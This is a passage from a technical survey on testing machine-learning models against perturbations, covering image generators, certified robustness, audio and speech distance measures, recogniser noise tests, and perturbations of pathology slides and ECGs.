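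A filter's true positive rate is the share of pictures without the right object that it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of valid pictures that it discards. The combined filter has a true positive rate of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.12, while the CLIP filter's rates are 0.90 and 0.36.

| | Combined filter | CLIP filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lost their class, removed | 88 | 90 |
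| Lost their class, kept | 12 | 10 |
| Valid, discarded | 108 | 324 |
| Valid, kept | 792 | 576 |

The CLIP filter removes two more bad pictures but also 216 more good ones, so bad pictures make up a slightly larger share of what it keeps (1.7% against 1.5%).

The discarded pictures are not easy to replace, because they tend to be the hard ones rather than a random selection. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of 600 easy valid pictures and half of 300 hard ones, which is 80% overall. If it gets all 100 bad pictures wrong, its score without a filter is 72%. If three quarters of the valid pictures that each filter discards are hard, the score becomes about 89% with the CLIP filter and 81% with the combined one. In the real results, accuracy also falls too far without a filter and not far enough with the CLIP filter.

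The final benchmark keeps 192,168 of 420,000 generated pictures. It keeps the pictures from a random start only if they pass at all six severities, which makes the severities comparable but favours scenes that still pass in heavy snow. People checked 300 pictures and found that three (1%) no longer showed their class, though with a sample of this size the true rate could be nearly 3%.

### Tests built from named features

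Newer image editors can follow a written instruction without a separate slider for each change. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test safety requirements. Each requirement has a precondition and a postcondition. For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the car must not accelerate.

An expert then lists features that shouldn't affect the requirement and arranges them in a tree. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour. Type then branches into truck, bus and saloon, and colour branches into black, green and blue. The test goes through the tree from the top down.

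1. The editor changes one feature and leaves the rest of the scene alone.
2. The model under test runs on the edited picture, and the program records any violation of the postcondition.
3. A vision-language model compares each failing picture with its original and describes the differences.
4. The program groups similar descriptions and uses the most common ones to choose the next features to change.

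The third step can find features that the expert left out. In the driving test, it identified teal vehicles as a source of failures, although the original tree didn't include teal.

For each feature, Mozumder and colleagues started with 100 pictures and made ten edits of each. Changing the vehicle ahead to green made the driving model violate the requirement in 39.7% of tests, compared with 11.3% for blue and 10.5% for a truck. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5% of tests, fewer than green vehicles in general. For a model that finds large rocks in pictures from Mars, dust storms caused failures in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused none.

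An edited picture is a valid test only if the precondition still holds. Automatic checks found that it held in 93.4% of the edited pictures, and the remaining 6.6% can't explain a failure rate of 39.7%. The precondition held in 99.7% of the edited Mars pictures, so invalid edits can't explain most of the dust-storm failures either, unless the checker was wrong.

Some other results are harder to interpret. One requirement is that the car should accelerate when its lane has a green light and no vehicle is close ahead. Changing the background led to failures in 63.7% of these tests. However, Mozumder and colleagues acknowledge that the green light isn't always clearly visible even in the original pictures. A model that doesn't accelerate in those cases may be behaving sensibly, even though it fails the requirement.

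On average, 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. The researchers left out several combinations of requirement and feature that had produced no failures in the first round, so this figure doesn't estimate how often irrelevant changes break these models. The tested networks are also small and specialised. The method is more useful for finding specific weaknesses, such as trouble with green vehicles, than for producing an overall score. If an expert wrongly marks a relevant feature as irrelevant, the test will count correct changes of behaviour as failures.

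### Changing concepts or changing codes

Some generators allow changes both along unnamed directions and to named features. The generator in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns a code into a list of concepts, such as the visible attributes of a bird, and then turns the concepts into a picture. A geometric perturbation adds a vector of length at most ε to the code. A semantic perturbation switches randomly chosen concepts from present to absent, or the reverse.

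They compare an ordinary image classifier with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of concepts and then uses only that list to choose a category. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the bottleneck makes a model more robust.

The answer depended on the perturbation and the measure of robustness. On pictures of 200 bird species, the bottleneck model changed its predictions more often than the ordinary classifier under both kinds of random change, but the difference was statistically reliable only when five concepts were switched. When an attacker searched for harmful changes, the bottleneck model was more robust than the ordinary classifier to changes in the code but less robust to changes in the concepts. On a task with ten very different categories, both models hardly ever changed their predictions, so the test couldn't show which was more robust. Adding categories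 that resembled the original ten made both models less stable.

These flip rates count any changed answer as instability. That is reasonable for a tiny change to the code, but much less so when five of the 15 concepts used for birds are switched. Wing colour or bill shape may distinguish one species from another, in which case a model that keeps its answer is excessively invariant. The reference label can't be used to tell instability from correct sensitivity, because it is the answer the two models agreed on for the unaltered picture. An evaluator would need labels for the changed birds, probably from bird experts.

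### Guarantees over a learned region

Some researchers try to prove that a model's answer stays the same throughout a learned region. A common method is randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading answer has probability p, the smoothed classifier can't change its answer within a distance of

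R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. In practice a program estimates p from samples and uses a cautious lower bound, so the guarantee has a small stated chance of being wrong.

Adding the noise to the latent code instead of the pixels gives a guarantee that covers all codes within R. Wong and Kolter did this for their CIFAR-10 corruptions. With the most noise they tried, the answer was correct and provably stable up to a code length of 3.9 for 39.4% of test pictures. They couldn't certify any picture up to a length of 10.2. Zhang and colleagues also give guarantees for concepts by switching each one at random, so the region is defined by the number of switched concepts instead of a length.

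*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) uses training examples directly, without a trained generator. For each input x, it finds the 500 nearest neighbours in a set of training examples, calculates the directions in which those neighbours vary, and adds more noise along the directions with more variation. If the neighbours have variance λⱼ along direction uⱼ, the robustness guarantee covers an ellipsoid around x that extends r√λⱼ in that direction. With r = 0.5, the ellipsoid extends 1 along a direction with variance 4 and 0.05 along one with variance 0.01.

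One task was to predict whether a person in a portrait is smiling. The table shows the share of 100 test pictures on which the answer was correct and had a guarantee.

| σ | Equal noise in every direction | Noise shaped by the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 92% |
| 1 | 45% | 86% |

The two methods change the input by different amounts at the same σ, which may explain part of the large difference. In a test on embeddings at σ = 1, equal noise moved one example a distance of 90.27, and shaped noise moved it 5.15. Niazi and colleagues point out this mismatch and report that restricting the directions still seems to help when the sizes are matched. The classifier with equal noise had collapsed to answering "no smile", so its 45% doesn't indicate partial success.

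A more basic problem is that the shaped noise may change the correct answer. Niazi and colleagues report that it can alter smiles and open or close mouths, among other variations. If the certified region around a smiling face includes faces that no longer smile, the classifier is guaranteed to get those faces wrong. The digit classifier with a proven radius of 0.4 failed in the same way when it kept its answer on images where people saw a different digit.

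The method chooses neighbours by distance and ignores their labels, so smiling and serious faces can both contribute to the directions. As in the example with the rotated factors, the unlabelled data doesn't indicate that the smile should stay fixed. Using only neighbours with the same label would probably reduce the problem, but a large enough step could still cross the boundary.

The guarantee also requires the method to keep using the noise calculated for x when the input moves to another point z in the ellipsoid. If someone submits z as a new photograph, the method finds new neighbours and calculates different noise, so the guarantee for x doesn't cover the resulting answer.

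The region is also extremely thin, because the neighbours supply at most 500 directions. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the guarantee would cover no movement in the other 150,000 or more independent directions, and would almost certainly exclude a change to a single pixel.

### What a guarantee covers when the generator is wrong

A guarantee for a learned set applies to the pictures that the generator makes, whether or not they match the real change. If the training pairs contained no headlight glare, a proof of robustness to "lighting" probably doesn't cover glare. If the generator sometimes switches the traffic light while changing the daylight, the model has to ignore the switch to be proved robust. A model can also fail the test because the generator adds odd textures that don't occur in real photographs.

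The guarantee can also miss a real photograph when the generator is only slightly wrong. Suppose the real evening photograph isn't in the learned set but is close to a generated picture that is. The guarantee covers the generated picture, but the model could still give a different answer for the real one. A second guarantee against pixel changes could cover the real photograph too, if it allowed changes as large as the difference between the two pictures.

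For the lighting data, it would have to cover a large distance. The images had 125 by 187 pixels in three colour channels, or 70,125 values, and the closest generated picture had a mean squared error of 0.006. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is a Euclidean distance of about √(70,125 × 0.006) = 20.5, nearly seven times the distance of 3 that is typical in tests of larger photographs. Deliberately chosen changes within such a distance can alter the category that people see.

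Generators that start from a code alone have the same difficulty with real photographs, because someone must first find a code that reproduces the photograph, and the match may be imperfect. Zhang and colleagues avoid this step by testing only pictures their generator made, and caution that results may differ for real inputs it can't reproduce.

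## Sound and speech

A digital sound recording is a time-ordered list of air-pressure readings, called samples, usually between −1 and 1. An evaluator can compare two recordings sample by sample with a norm distance, as with pixels in images. But two recordings that sound identical can be further apart by this measure than speech and silence.

### Decibels, delays and inverted waves

Audio researchers usually express the strength of a change as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels (dB):

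SNR = 10 log₁₀(P(x) / P(v))

Here P(x) is the power of the original recording x, its average squared sample value, and P(v) is the power of the change v. Suppose the speech has a power of 0.01 and the added noise a power of 0.0001. The ratio is 100, so the SNR is 10 × log₁₀(100) = 20 dB. Doubling every noise sample quadruples the noise's power and lowers the SNR by 6 dB, to 14 dB. A lower SNR means a higher severity, and at 0 dB the noise has the same power as the speech.

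The formula counts every difference as noise. Flipping the sign of every sample produces a recording that sounds the same when played on its own, but the change is v = −2x, which has four times the power of the recording, so the SNR is −6 dB. Replacing the recording with silence is a change of v = −x, which gives 0 dB. By this measure, silence is closer to the original than the inverted copy is, just as the grey card was closer to the stripes than their shifted copy.

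A small delay can have the same effect. At 16,000 samples per second, a pure tone of 1,000 cycles per second repeats every 16 samples, so delaying it by eight samples (half a millisecond) inverts it and again gives −6 dB.

Delays and inversions change the phase of a sound, which is the point in its cycle at which each component wave starts. *Fréchet Audio Distance* (2018) reports that listeners notice when a program discards and reconstructs the phase, although the result is often acceptable. To tolerate small delays better, many distances compare spectrograms, which record how much energy a sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. But Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues point out in *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (2020) that phase changes can make the energy values fluctuate at random. When two recordings are very similar, these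 fluctuations can be larger than the real difference between them.

### How one sound hides another

A loud sound can hide a quieter one that is close to it in pitch or time, an effect called masking. A faint hiss may be inaudible during a vowel but obvious in the pause before it. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) note in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* that changes of the same size can therefore affect listeners differently depending on the surrounding sounds.

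Pauses also distort the SNR. Suppose a person talks for one second of a two-second clip, with steady noise throughout. Averaging over the whole clip halves the speech power but leaves the noise power unchanged, so the SNR is 3 dB lower than it is for the spoken part alone. Adding another two seconds of noise without speech would lower it by 3 dB more, although the words would be just as clear.

Models of hearing can estimate a masking threshold, the level below which a change should be inaudible at each frequency and moment. Using this estimate to design changes makes them harder to hear, but listeners may still notice them. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), people judged altered recordings different from the originals 95% of the time when the changes were designed without the threshold, and 71% of the time when they were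 designed with it. The changes also had to meet another requirement that made them easier to hear, so the 71% isn't a fair measure of the hearing model alone.

### A loudness limit that listeners didn't confirm

Some tests of speech systems have limited a change by comparing its loudest sample with the loudest sample of the speech:

dB_max(v) − dB_max(x), where dB_max(x) = max 20 log₁₀ |xᵢ|

Researchers had treated a change to speech as acceptable if it was below −32 dB, meaning its peak was at most 2.5% of the speech's peak. Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022) compared such conventional measures with the judgements of 36 listeners and concluded that the measures don't reliably represent human perception.

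In an earlier version with 18 listeners, *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) altered one-second recordings of commands such as "yes" and "stop" with patterns that mislead a classifier. Depending on the command, 89% to 99% of the altered clips met the −32 dB limit. But most clips failed it when the researchers compared average levels in only the quiet parts around the word. In about half of them, the change was at least a tenth as strong as the background.

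Listeners heard the clean and altered versions of a clip, then one of the two again, and said which it was. Guessing gives 50%.

| Loudness of the original clip | Correct answers (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% |
| Medium | 91.7% |
| High | 55.6% |

Some of this pattern is expected with any relative measure, because a change of fixed size is a smaller share of a louder clip. The fixed limit is harder to defend, because listeners easily detected changes of a kind that nearly always stayed within it. Each row has only 36 answers, so the true figure for loud clips could be from 38% to 72%.

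The changes were audible but didn't alter the command. People misidentified only four of the 106 altered clips and nine of the 110 clean ones, so the changes preserved the labels for command recognition. They wouldn't preserve labels for whether a recording sounds natural, since listeners rated 65.5% of the clean clips as free of obvious artificial noise but only 33% of the altered ones.

The choice of measure can reverse which of two changes is rated louder. The project's web page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, includes one clip with a change of −30 dB on the conventional measure and another with a change of −32 dB. On the researchers' own measure, the changes are −13 dB and −7 dB, which makes the second clip's change the louder one. In the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021),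 Vadillo says that different types of audio will probably need different measures.

### Words, voice, manner, room and noise

A speech recording contains the words, the speaker's voice, the emotion and emphasis, the echo of the room, and any background noise. The table shows how changing each of these affects the correct answer for four tasks.

| Change | Transcribe the words | Recognise the speaker | Recognise the emotion | Reply in a spoken dialogue |
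|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" becomes "Thursday" | New | Same | Same | New |
| Another person says the same words in the same manner | Same | New | Same | Usually same |
| The speaker sounds angry instead of calm | Same | Same | New | Often new |
| The emphasis moves to another word | Same | Same | Usually same | Often new |
| The room has more echo | Same while the words are clear | Same while the voice is recognisable | Usually same | Usually same |
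| There is a mild background hiss | Same | Same | Usually same | Usually same |
| The wave is inverted or slightly delayed | Same | Same | Same | Same |

These entries follow from what each task asks for, and a panel would have to settle the ones marked "usually" or "often". Dialogue is the hardest column because a reply can depend on any layer. "Call my mother" requires a different action if someone else says it, and the answer to "What's that noise?" depends on the background sound. Stressing "she" in "I didn't say she took it" suggests that somebody else did.

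Records of who spoke give better speaker labels than a panel does, and calculating speed from the recording gives better speed labels. In *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), two people comparing pairs of clips were right 83.0% of the time about whether both clips had the same speaker and 77.8% of the time about which was faster. For emotion, there is often no such record to use instead of a panel.

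Manakul and colleagues mainly studied AudioJudge, a method in which an audio-language model (a system that takes both sound and text) compares two recordings. They tested its resistance to noise only when it judged the content of spoken chatbot answers. They left out non-lexical tasks, which concern something other than the words, because noise could change the correct labels. For example, hiss worsens a recording's sound quality, so a judge should lower its rating.

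At an SNR of 1 dB, GPT-4o-Audio kept 73% of its ties and 85% to 93% of its other verdicts, while random choice among three verdicts would match a third of the time. This is good evidence that its verdicts are stable, but weaker evidence that it still recognized the words, because all the models tested tended to prefer the longer of two answers that people had rated as equal, and noise doesn't hide an answer's length.

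### DPAM and the just noticeable difference

DPAM is a perceptual distance for speech, learned from people's judgments of whether two recordings are exactly the same. Manocha and colleagues collected these judgments in four steps.

1. They degraded a speech clip of about 2.5 seconds to make a reference, then chose a further change, such as noise, echo, compression, missing samples or a combination.
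2. They applied the change at a strength between 0 and 100, and a listener said "same" or "different".
3. A program estimated the listener's just noticeable difference from all the answers so far, assuming that the chance of "different" rises along a bell curve's cumulative total.
4. The next comparison used the estimated strength. If a listener had said "same" at 20 and 35 and "different" at 50 and 80, the next test would fall between 35 and 50.

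This avoids spending time on comparisons with obvious answers. Each set had 30 comparisons, six of them attention checks. The researchers kept 1,812 of 2,000 sets, or about 55,000 judgements. The answers split almost evenly, with 25,782 "same" and 26,130 "different", as expected near the threshold.

DPAM compares a network's activations for the two recordings, as LPIPS does for images, and learns from these answers. During training, clips sometimes had a quarter of a second of silence added to the start or end, so that DPAM would learn to ignore delays.

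Same-or-different answers give DPAM a threshold distance at which people are equally likely to answer "same" or "different", which forced choices can't provide. But DPAM is less accurate at ordering distortions than the same kind of network trained only to classify sounds. On forced choices about simulated distortions, DPAM matched people's answers 71.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the classification network. Most of DPAM's data also lies near the threshold, so its scale is poorly constrained for large changes.

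### CDPAM's two halves

In *CDPAM*, Manocha, Jin and colleagues (2021) tried to make the distance work for larger changes and unfamiliar speech. Their network represents a recording with 1,024 numbers, half for acoustics and half for content. It learns to give similar acoustic codes to recordings with the same distortion but different content, and similar content codes to recordings with the same content but different distortions.

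The researchers then trained a distance on the acoustic half, using the DPAM judgements and about 30,000 new answers to the question "Is A or B closer to reference C?" They varied the volume by up to 20 dB during training so that loudness would not affect the distance.

The table shows how well each measure's ranking matched listeners' quality ratings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. PESQ and ViSQOL are older measures of speech quality that experts designed by hand.

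| What listeners rated | Squared difference | PESQ | ViSQOL | DPAM | CDPAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words inserted into speech | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Synthetic speech | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Restored high frequencies | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Speech with echo removed | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Speech with noise and echo removed | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
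| Separated sounds | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Converted voices | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Speech with noise removed | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

DPAM does well on the first three collections but falls behind PESQ on the other five, where many differences are large. CDPAM is best on seven of the eight, but it is less precise than DPAM on subtle differences. It agrees with 75.9% of forced choices about restored high frequencies, compared with 87.7% for DPAM. The two papers also report different forced-choice scores for the same measures on the synthetic speech. PESQ gets 88.6% in one and 67.1% in the other, so those scores are a poor basis for comparison.

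CDPAM separates fewer layers than most speech tasks need, because its content half covers both the words and the speaker. Its distance comes from the acoustic half, so changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in the same voice and room should produce a small distance if the separation works, even though the correct transcript changes. An evaluator can use CDPAM to check how audible a noise is, but needs another measure for changes of words or voice.

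### Eighteen thousand pairs of music clips

Liu and colleagues tested whether common measures also work for music. They recruited 200 volunteers, 50 of them with a musical background, and altered ten-second clips in six ways: adding two kinds of general noise, adding noise in one frequency band, shifting the pitch, changing the speed, and reducing the difference between loud and soft passages. At least five people rated each of the 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips.

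The paper gives the number of originals as 1,000 tracks in one place and 3,000 reference tracks in another. Six versions of 3,000 clips would make 18,000 pairs, so the figures are consistent if each track supplied three clips, though the paper doesn't say so. The workload was also heavy, since five ratings per pair make at least 90,000 ratings, or an average of 450 per volunteer, in addition to 45,000 forced choices.

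The table shows how closely each measure followed the forced choices. The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) compares the distributions of two sets of embeddings, which here come from MERT, a network trained on music. PAMT is the study's own measure.

| Measure | Correlation with listeners |
|---|---|
| CDPAM | 0.22 |
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q (a model of hearing) | 0.31 |
| Difference between spectrograms | 0.32 |
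| FAD with MERT | 0.44 |
| PAMT | 0.65 |

CDPAM did worse than the plain SNR, presumably because it was trained on speech. The SNR is poorly suited to measuring changes in pitch and speed. Shifting a tune up by a semitone misaligns its samples with the original's, and the SNR falls to about −3 dB. A shift of five semitones gives roughly the same value, though it sounds much more different.

Listeners compared versions of the same clip, and a version's score is the number of times they chose it. This score only ranks the six versions of a clip and has no common scale across clips, so even a measure that ordered every set perfectly could fall short of 1. PAMT was trained on the same six types of change that appear in the test, so its 0.65 may not hold for other types.

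As with images, whether a perturbation should change the answer depends on the task. A pitch shift preserves the label if the task is to name the song, but not if it is to name the key.

### Noise and echo in tests of speech recognisers

Evaluators usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. A recogniser that outputs 12 wrong words for a ten-word sentence makes ten substitutions and two insertions, so its word error rate is 120%.

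In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people in an echo-free room and simulated how they would sound in 14 furnished rooms. The room affects how much speech and noise reach the microphone, so they measured the signal-to-noise ratio after the simulation, using only the parts where the person was speaking. They left gaps between the noise levels so that small errors couldn't move a clip from one level to another. The table covers the 15 leading recognisers.

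| Condition | Mean word error rate | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| No room or added noise | 4.4% | 3.8% to 5.4% |
| Room, SNR of at least 14 dB | 10.1% | 6.7% to 15.1% |
| Room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% to 29.5% |
| Room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% to 57.0% |

Recognisers that perform almost equally on clean speech differ by nearly 29 points in the worst condition. A moving speaker adds only 1.3 to 2.7 points. The simulation seems realistic enough for this purpose, since mean error rates were 27.7% in a simulated office and 29.0% with echoes measured in the real one. An evaluator would also need to know how many of the words people can make out at low SNR before counting the errors there as oversensitivity.

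*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) compares clean and echoing versions of the same speech and finds that echo alone raises the word error rate of five Whisper recognisers by 2.3 to 15.5 points. The largest model is affected least.

The error rate doesn't always rise with severity. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested recognisers at nine noise levels, from 20 dB down to −20 dB. The smallest Whisper model's error rate on Javanese was 60% on clean speech and 149% at −10 dB, but fell to 122% at −20 dB. The drop probably occurred because the model output fewer spurious words once almost no speech was audible, not because it recognised more speech correctly.

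*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) sorts existing recordings by estimated noise level instead of adding noise to them. The noise is then real, but the noisy clips may also have different speakers, microphones and topics, so noise may not be the only cause of the errors.

### Wrong transcripts and missing words

A noise test built from a public benchmark also includes that benchmark's mistakes. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) studied VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches whose official transcripts sometimes contradict the audio. The six recognisers with the lowest error rates reproduced 18% to 30% of the identified mistakes. The recognisers seemed to respond to the sound of the benchmark's recordings, because the effect weakened for many of them when a generic synthetic voice read the same text.

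Adding noise at 10 dB hardly changed overall error rates, but it cut the rate at which one recogniser copied mistakes in the transcripts from 22% to 3%. Another recogniser's rate stayed at 29%. When noise stops a recogniser from copying a wrong transcript, its official score gets worse even though its output is closer to what the person said.

Lebryk and colleagues also silenced spoken numbers, along with a 120-millisecond margin and any other mention of the same number in the clip. The best recognisers still produced the exact number about 40% of the time on audiobook recordings. One recogniser did so 36% of the time on the VoxPopuli numbers that were hardest to guess from the surrounding text. If the task is to transcribe what is audible, this is excessive invariance, because the output keeps a word that is no longer in the correct transcript.

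Combining silence with echo makes the result harder to interpret. Echo can carry part of a spoken number past the silenced stretch, so a recogniser that transcribes the number correctly may be using the echo.

### Audio-language models

The cleanest test of oversensitivity adds sound to a text-only question, since the sound can't change the correct answer. *When Silence Matters* (2025) reports that irrelevant audio disrupted models' reasoning, and that longer or louder audio disrupted it more. Silence was as disruptive as synthetic noise. Larger models were less affected, but none was fully stable.

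When a model answers questions about audio, its answers may be stable under noise because it can still use the audio, or because it ignores the audio and guesses from the text. *MMSU* (2025), a test of spoken language understanding, added noise at half the amplitude of the speech and then at equal amplitude (signal-to-noise ratios of 6 dB and 0 dB, if amplitude means the typical magnitude of a sample). Accuracy fell only slightly, and the study concludes that the models were using the audio. The small drop is weak evidence for this conclusion, because noise would not change the answers of a model that ignored the audio.

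Removing the audio completely helps to tell the two apart. In *AnchorPrompt*, Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) replaced recordings with silence and found that Audio Flamingo 3 still chose an answer to every question. Qwen3-Omni did so for 17% to 39% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and otherwise declined or gave no valid choice.

*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, perturbed recordings with increasing severity, adding noise at 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 dB and separately silencing 20% to 100% of each recording in scattered pieces. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni were fairly stable down to 0 dB and up to 60% silence, then deteriorated sharply.

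Even at noise levels where accuracy is relatively stable, a model's responses can change more than its accuracy does. In the *AnchorPrompt* tests, noise at 10 and 0 dB lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on one benchmark from 73.0% to 68.9%, but changed its response on 15.6% of the questions.

Both studies also overlaid recordings with a synthetic voice speaking a wrong answer. In the 2025 study, this lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy at identifying animals from about 75% to 25%. The 2026 study used this change only on identification tasks, because an extra word could alter the correct answer to a question about what people say. If the task is to identify a barking dog, the added voice doesn't change the correct answer. But if the task is to name the speaker's gender, the recording now has two speakers and it is unclear which one the question refers to.

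The 2026 study also trained models to respond "cannot determine" when the recording was completely silent or the noise was at −20 dB. At every milder step, it trained them to repeat their answer to the clean recording, even with 80% of the recording silent or noise ten times as powerful as the recording. One audible bark may be enough to identify a dog, but a question about a single word can't be answered from the recording if that word has been silenced. Choosing the target response by severity alone can therefore teach a model to guess. A panel could listen to the altered clips and mark where each question stops being answerable.

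## Medical images, sensor readings and robot cameras

Most people can tell whether a car is visible through frost, so volunteers can decide how much frost a model should tolerate when detecting cars. They couldn't say whether two tissue slides support the same diagnosis, or whether a stretched ECG still indicates a healthy heart. For such tasks, the labels have to come from expert judgement, physical measurement, or what happens when a machine acts on the input.

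### Tissue slides that don't quite line up

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible. A routine stain shows the cells' structure, and special stains show particular proteins, such as HER2 in breast cancer. Virtual staining programs predict the special stain from the routine slide. The paired images used to train them usually come from neighbouring slices, which deform separately and never line up exactly. A useful distance should therefore change little under slight misalignment but increase when there is a real mismatch.

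Gubanov, Illarionova and colleagues (2026), in *HAPS*, tested how common metrics react to misalignment. They compared patches of 256 by 256 pixels with altered copies of themselves. They shifted the copies by 1.3 to 10.2 pixels in four steps, rotated them by 2, 4, 8 or 12 degrees, or warped them elastically at five strengths. Their early-saturation index is

ES_k = |M_k − M₀| / |M_max − M₀|

Here M₀ is the median score for identical patches, M_k the median at step k, and M_max the median at the strongest distortion. If a similarity score falls from 1 to 0.6 at the first step and to 0.2 at the last, ES₁ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table shows ES₁ for five metrics. The first row gives the value for a metric that responds in exact proportion to the distortion. PSNR is the peak signal-to-noise ratio.

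| Metric | Shift of 1.3 pixels | Rotation of 2 degrees | Mildest warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional response | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| PSNR | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| SSIM (31-pixel window) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| LPIPS (SqueezeNet) | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| DISTS | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| HAPS | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

A rotation of two degrees causes 59% of SSIM's total drop, so SSIM has little range left to distinguish a bad misalignment from a worse one. HAPS, the study's own metric, responds roughly in proportion to small shifts and rotations, but it reacts more strongly than SSIM or LPIPS to the mildest warp, so it isn't robust to every kind of misalignment. The researchers assumed that the small distortions were harmless without asking a pathologist. That assumption seems safe for a shift of 1.3 pixels but less so for a strong warp, which can change the shape of cell nuclei.

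HAPS runs both images through a network trained on 22,000 tissue slides and correlates their activation maps, channel by channel, at four layers. The distance for a layer is 1 minus the average correlation. The score is a weighted sum of the four distances, with weights fitted to one senior pathologist's ratings of real stain pairs. On seven slides kept for testing, the rank correlation with the pathologist's ratings was 0.54 for HAPS, 0.49 for the best version of LPIPS and 0.35 for SSIM. The lead over LPIPS is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure (about 0.12), and another pathologist might have rated the pairs differently.

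A change that matters far more to the patient could leave the HAPS score almost unchanged. Pathologists grade HER2 by how strongly and completely the stain colours the edges of tumour cells. Darkening those edges can turn a borderline result into a positive one, and so change the treatment, without moving any cells. Uniform scaling doesn't affect correlation, so activations of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with activations of 2, 4 and 6. If stronger staining mainly scales the activations, the HAPS distance will be close to zero. This tolerance is useful for checking alignment between stains of different colours, which is the metric's purpose. Someone testing a program that grades HER2 would need a distance that is insensitive to the shift but sensitive to darker edges.

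### Four changes to a heart trace

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin. A normal beat has a small P wave, a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex, and a rounded T wave. Doctors read the rate, the regularity of the beats, the heights of the waves and the intervals between them. A standard recording has 12 leads, each showing the heart's activity from a different angle.

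Developers often alter ECGs to get more training examples. *A Novel Data Augmentation Strategy for Robust Deep Learning Classification* (2025) multiplies the voltage by 1.2 and stretches or compresses time by up to 10%, among other changes. These changes are small, but many diagnoses depend on fixed limits.

| Change | What it usually preserves | What it can create or erase |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the voltage by 1.2 | Rate, rhythm and intervals | A sign of thickened heart muscle: combined wave heights of 3.0 millivolts become 3.6, above a common limit of 3.5 |
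| Stretch time by 10% | Wave heights and order | A conduction delay: 190 milliseconds from P wave to QRS become 209, above the usual limit of 200 |
| Add noise | Rate, while the QRS spikes stand out | The P waves, whose absence is a sign of atrial fibrillation |
| Crop the recording | The shape of the remaining beats | An occasional early beat |

Compressing time by 10% raises a heart rate of 95 beats per minute to 106, above the usual limit of 100. Stretching each beat by a different amount is worse, because it makes a regular rhythm irregular, which is another sign of atrial fibrillation. *Comparative Analysis of Data Augmentation for Clinical ECG Classification with STAR* (Nemati, 2025) proposes warping time only between one tall peak and the next. This keeps the waves in order, but the P wave could still end up too far from the QRS complex.

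Nemati also warns that cropping can lose clinical landmarks, yet the same study randomly crops long recordings to 4,096 samples, or 8.2 seconds at 500 samples per second. If a one-minute recording contains a single early beat, only about one crop in seven will include it, and the other six will still be labeled as having one.

Whether noise is realistic depends partly on physics. *TRACE* (2026) tests ECG classifiers with independent noise on all 12 leads, with the same slow drift on every lead, and with two random leads set to zero. In a standard recording, lead III equals lead II minus lead I. Neither the noise nor the drift preserves this relation, so a real electrode fault wouldn't produce quite these patterns. A doctor could use the relation to reconstruct a missing lead III, but a missing chest lead may have held the only sign of disease.

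*TRACE* also rescales every lead to the same standard deviation before classification, so multiplying the voltage by 1.2 doesn't change the classifier's input. This helps with measuring rhythm, but it makes the classifier excessively invariant to absolute wave heights, which can indicate thickened heart muscle.

### Measuring the trace again after the edit

An evaluator can avoid guessing which features survived by measuring them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-RSI*, edit an ECG to change one feature and protect the others. For a recording S, an edited version S′ and a requested change Δ_k in feature k, they calculate

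target error = |[f_k(S′) − f_k(S)] − Δ_k|

drift of a protected feature j = |f_j(S′) − f_j(S)|

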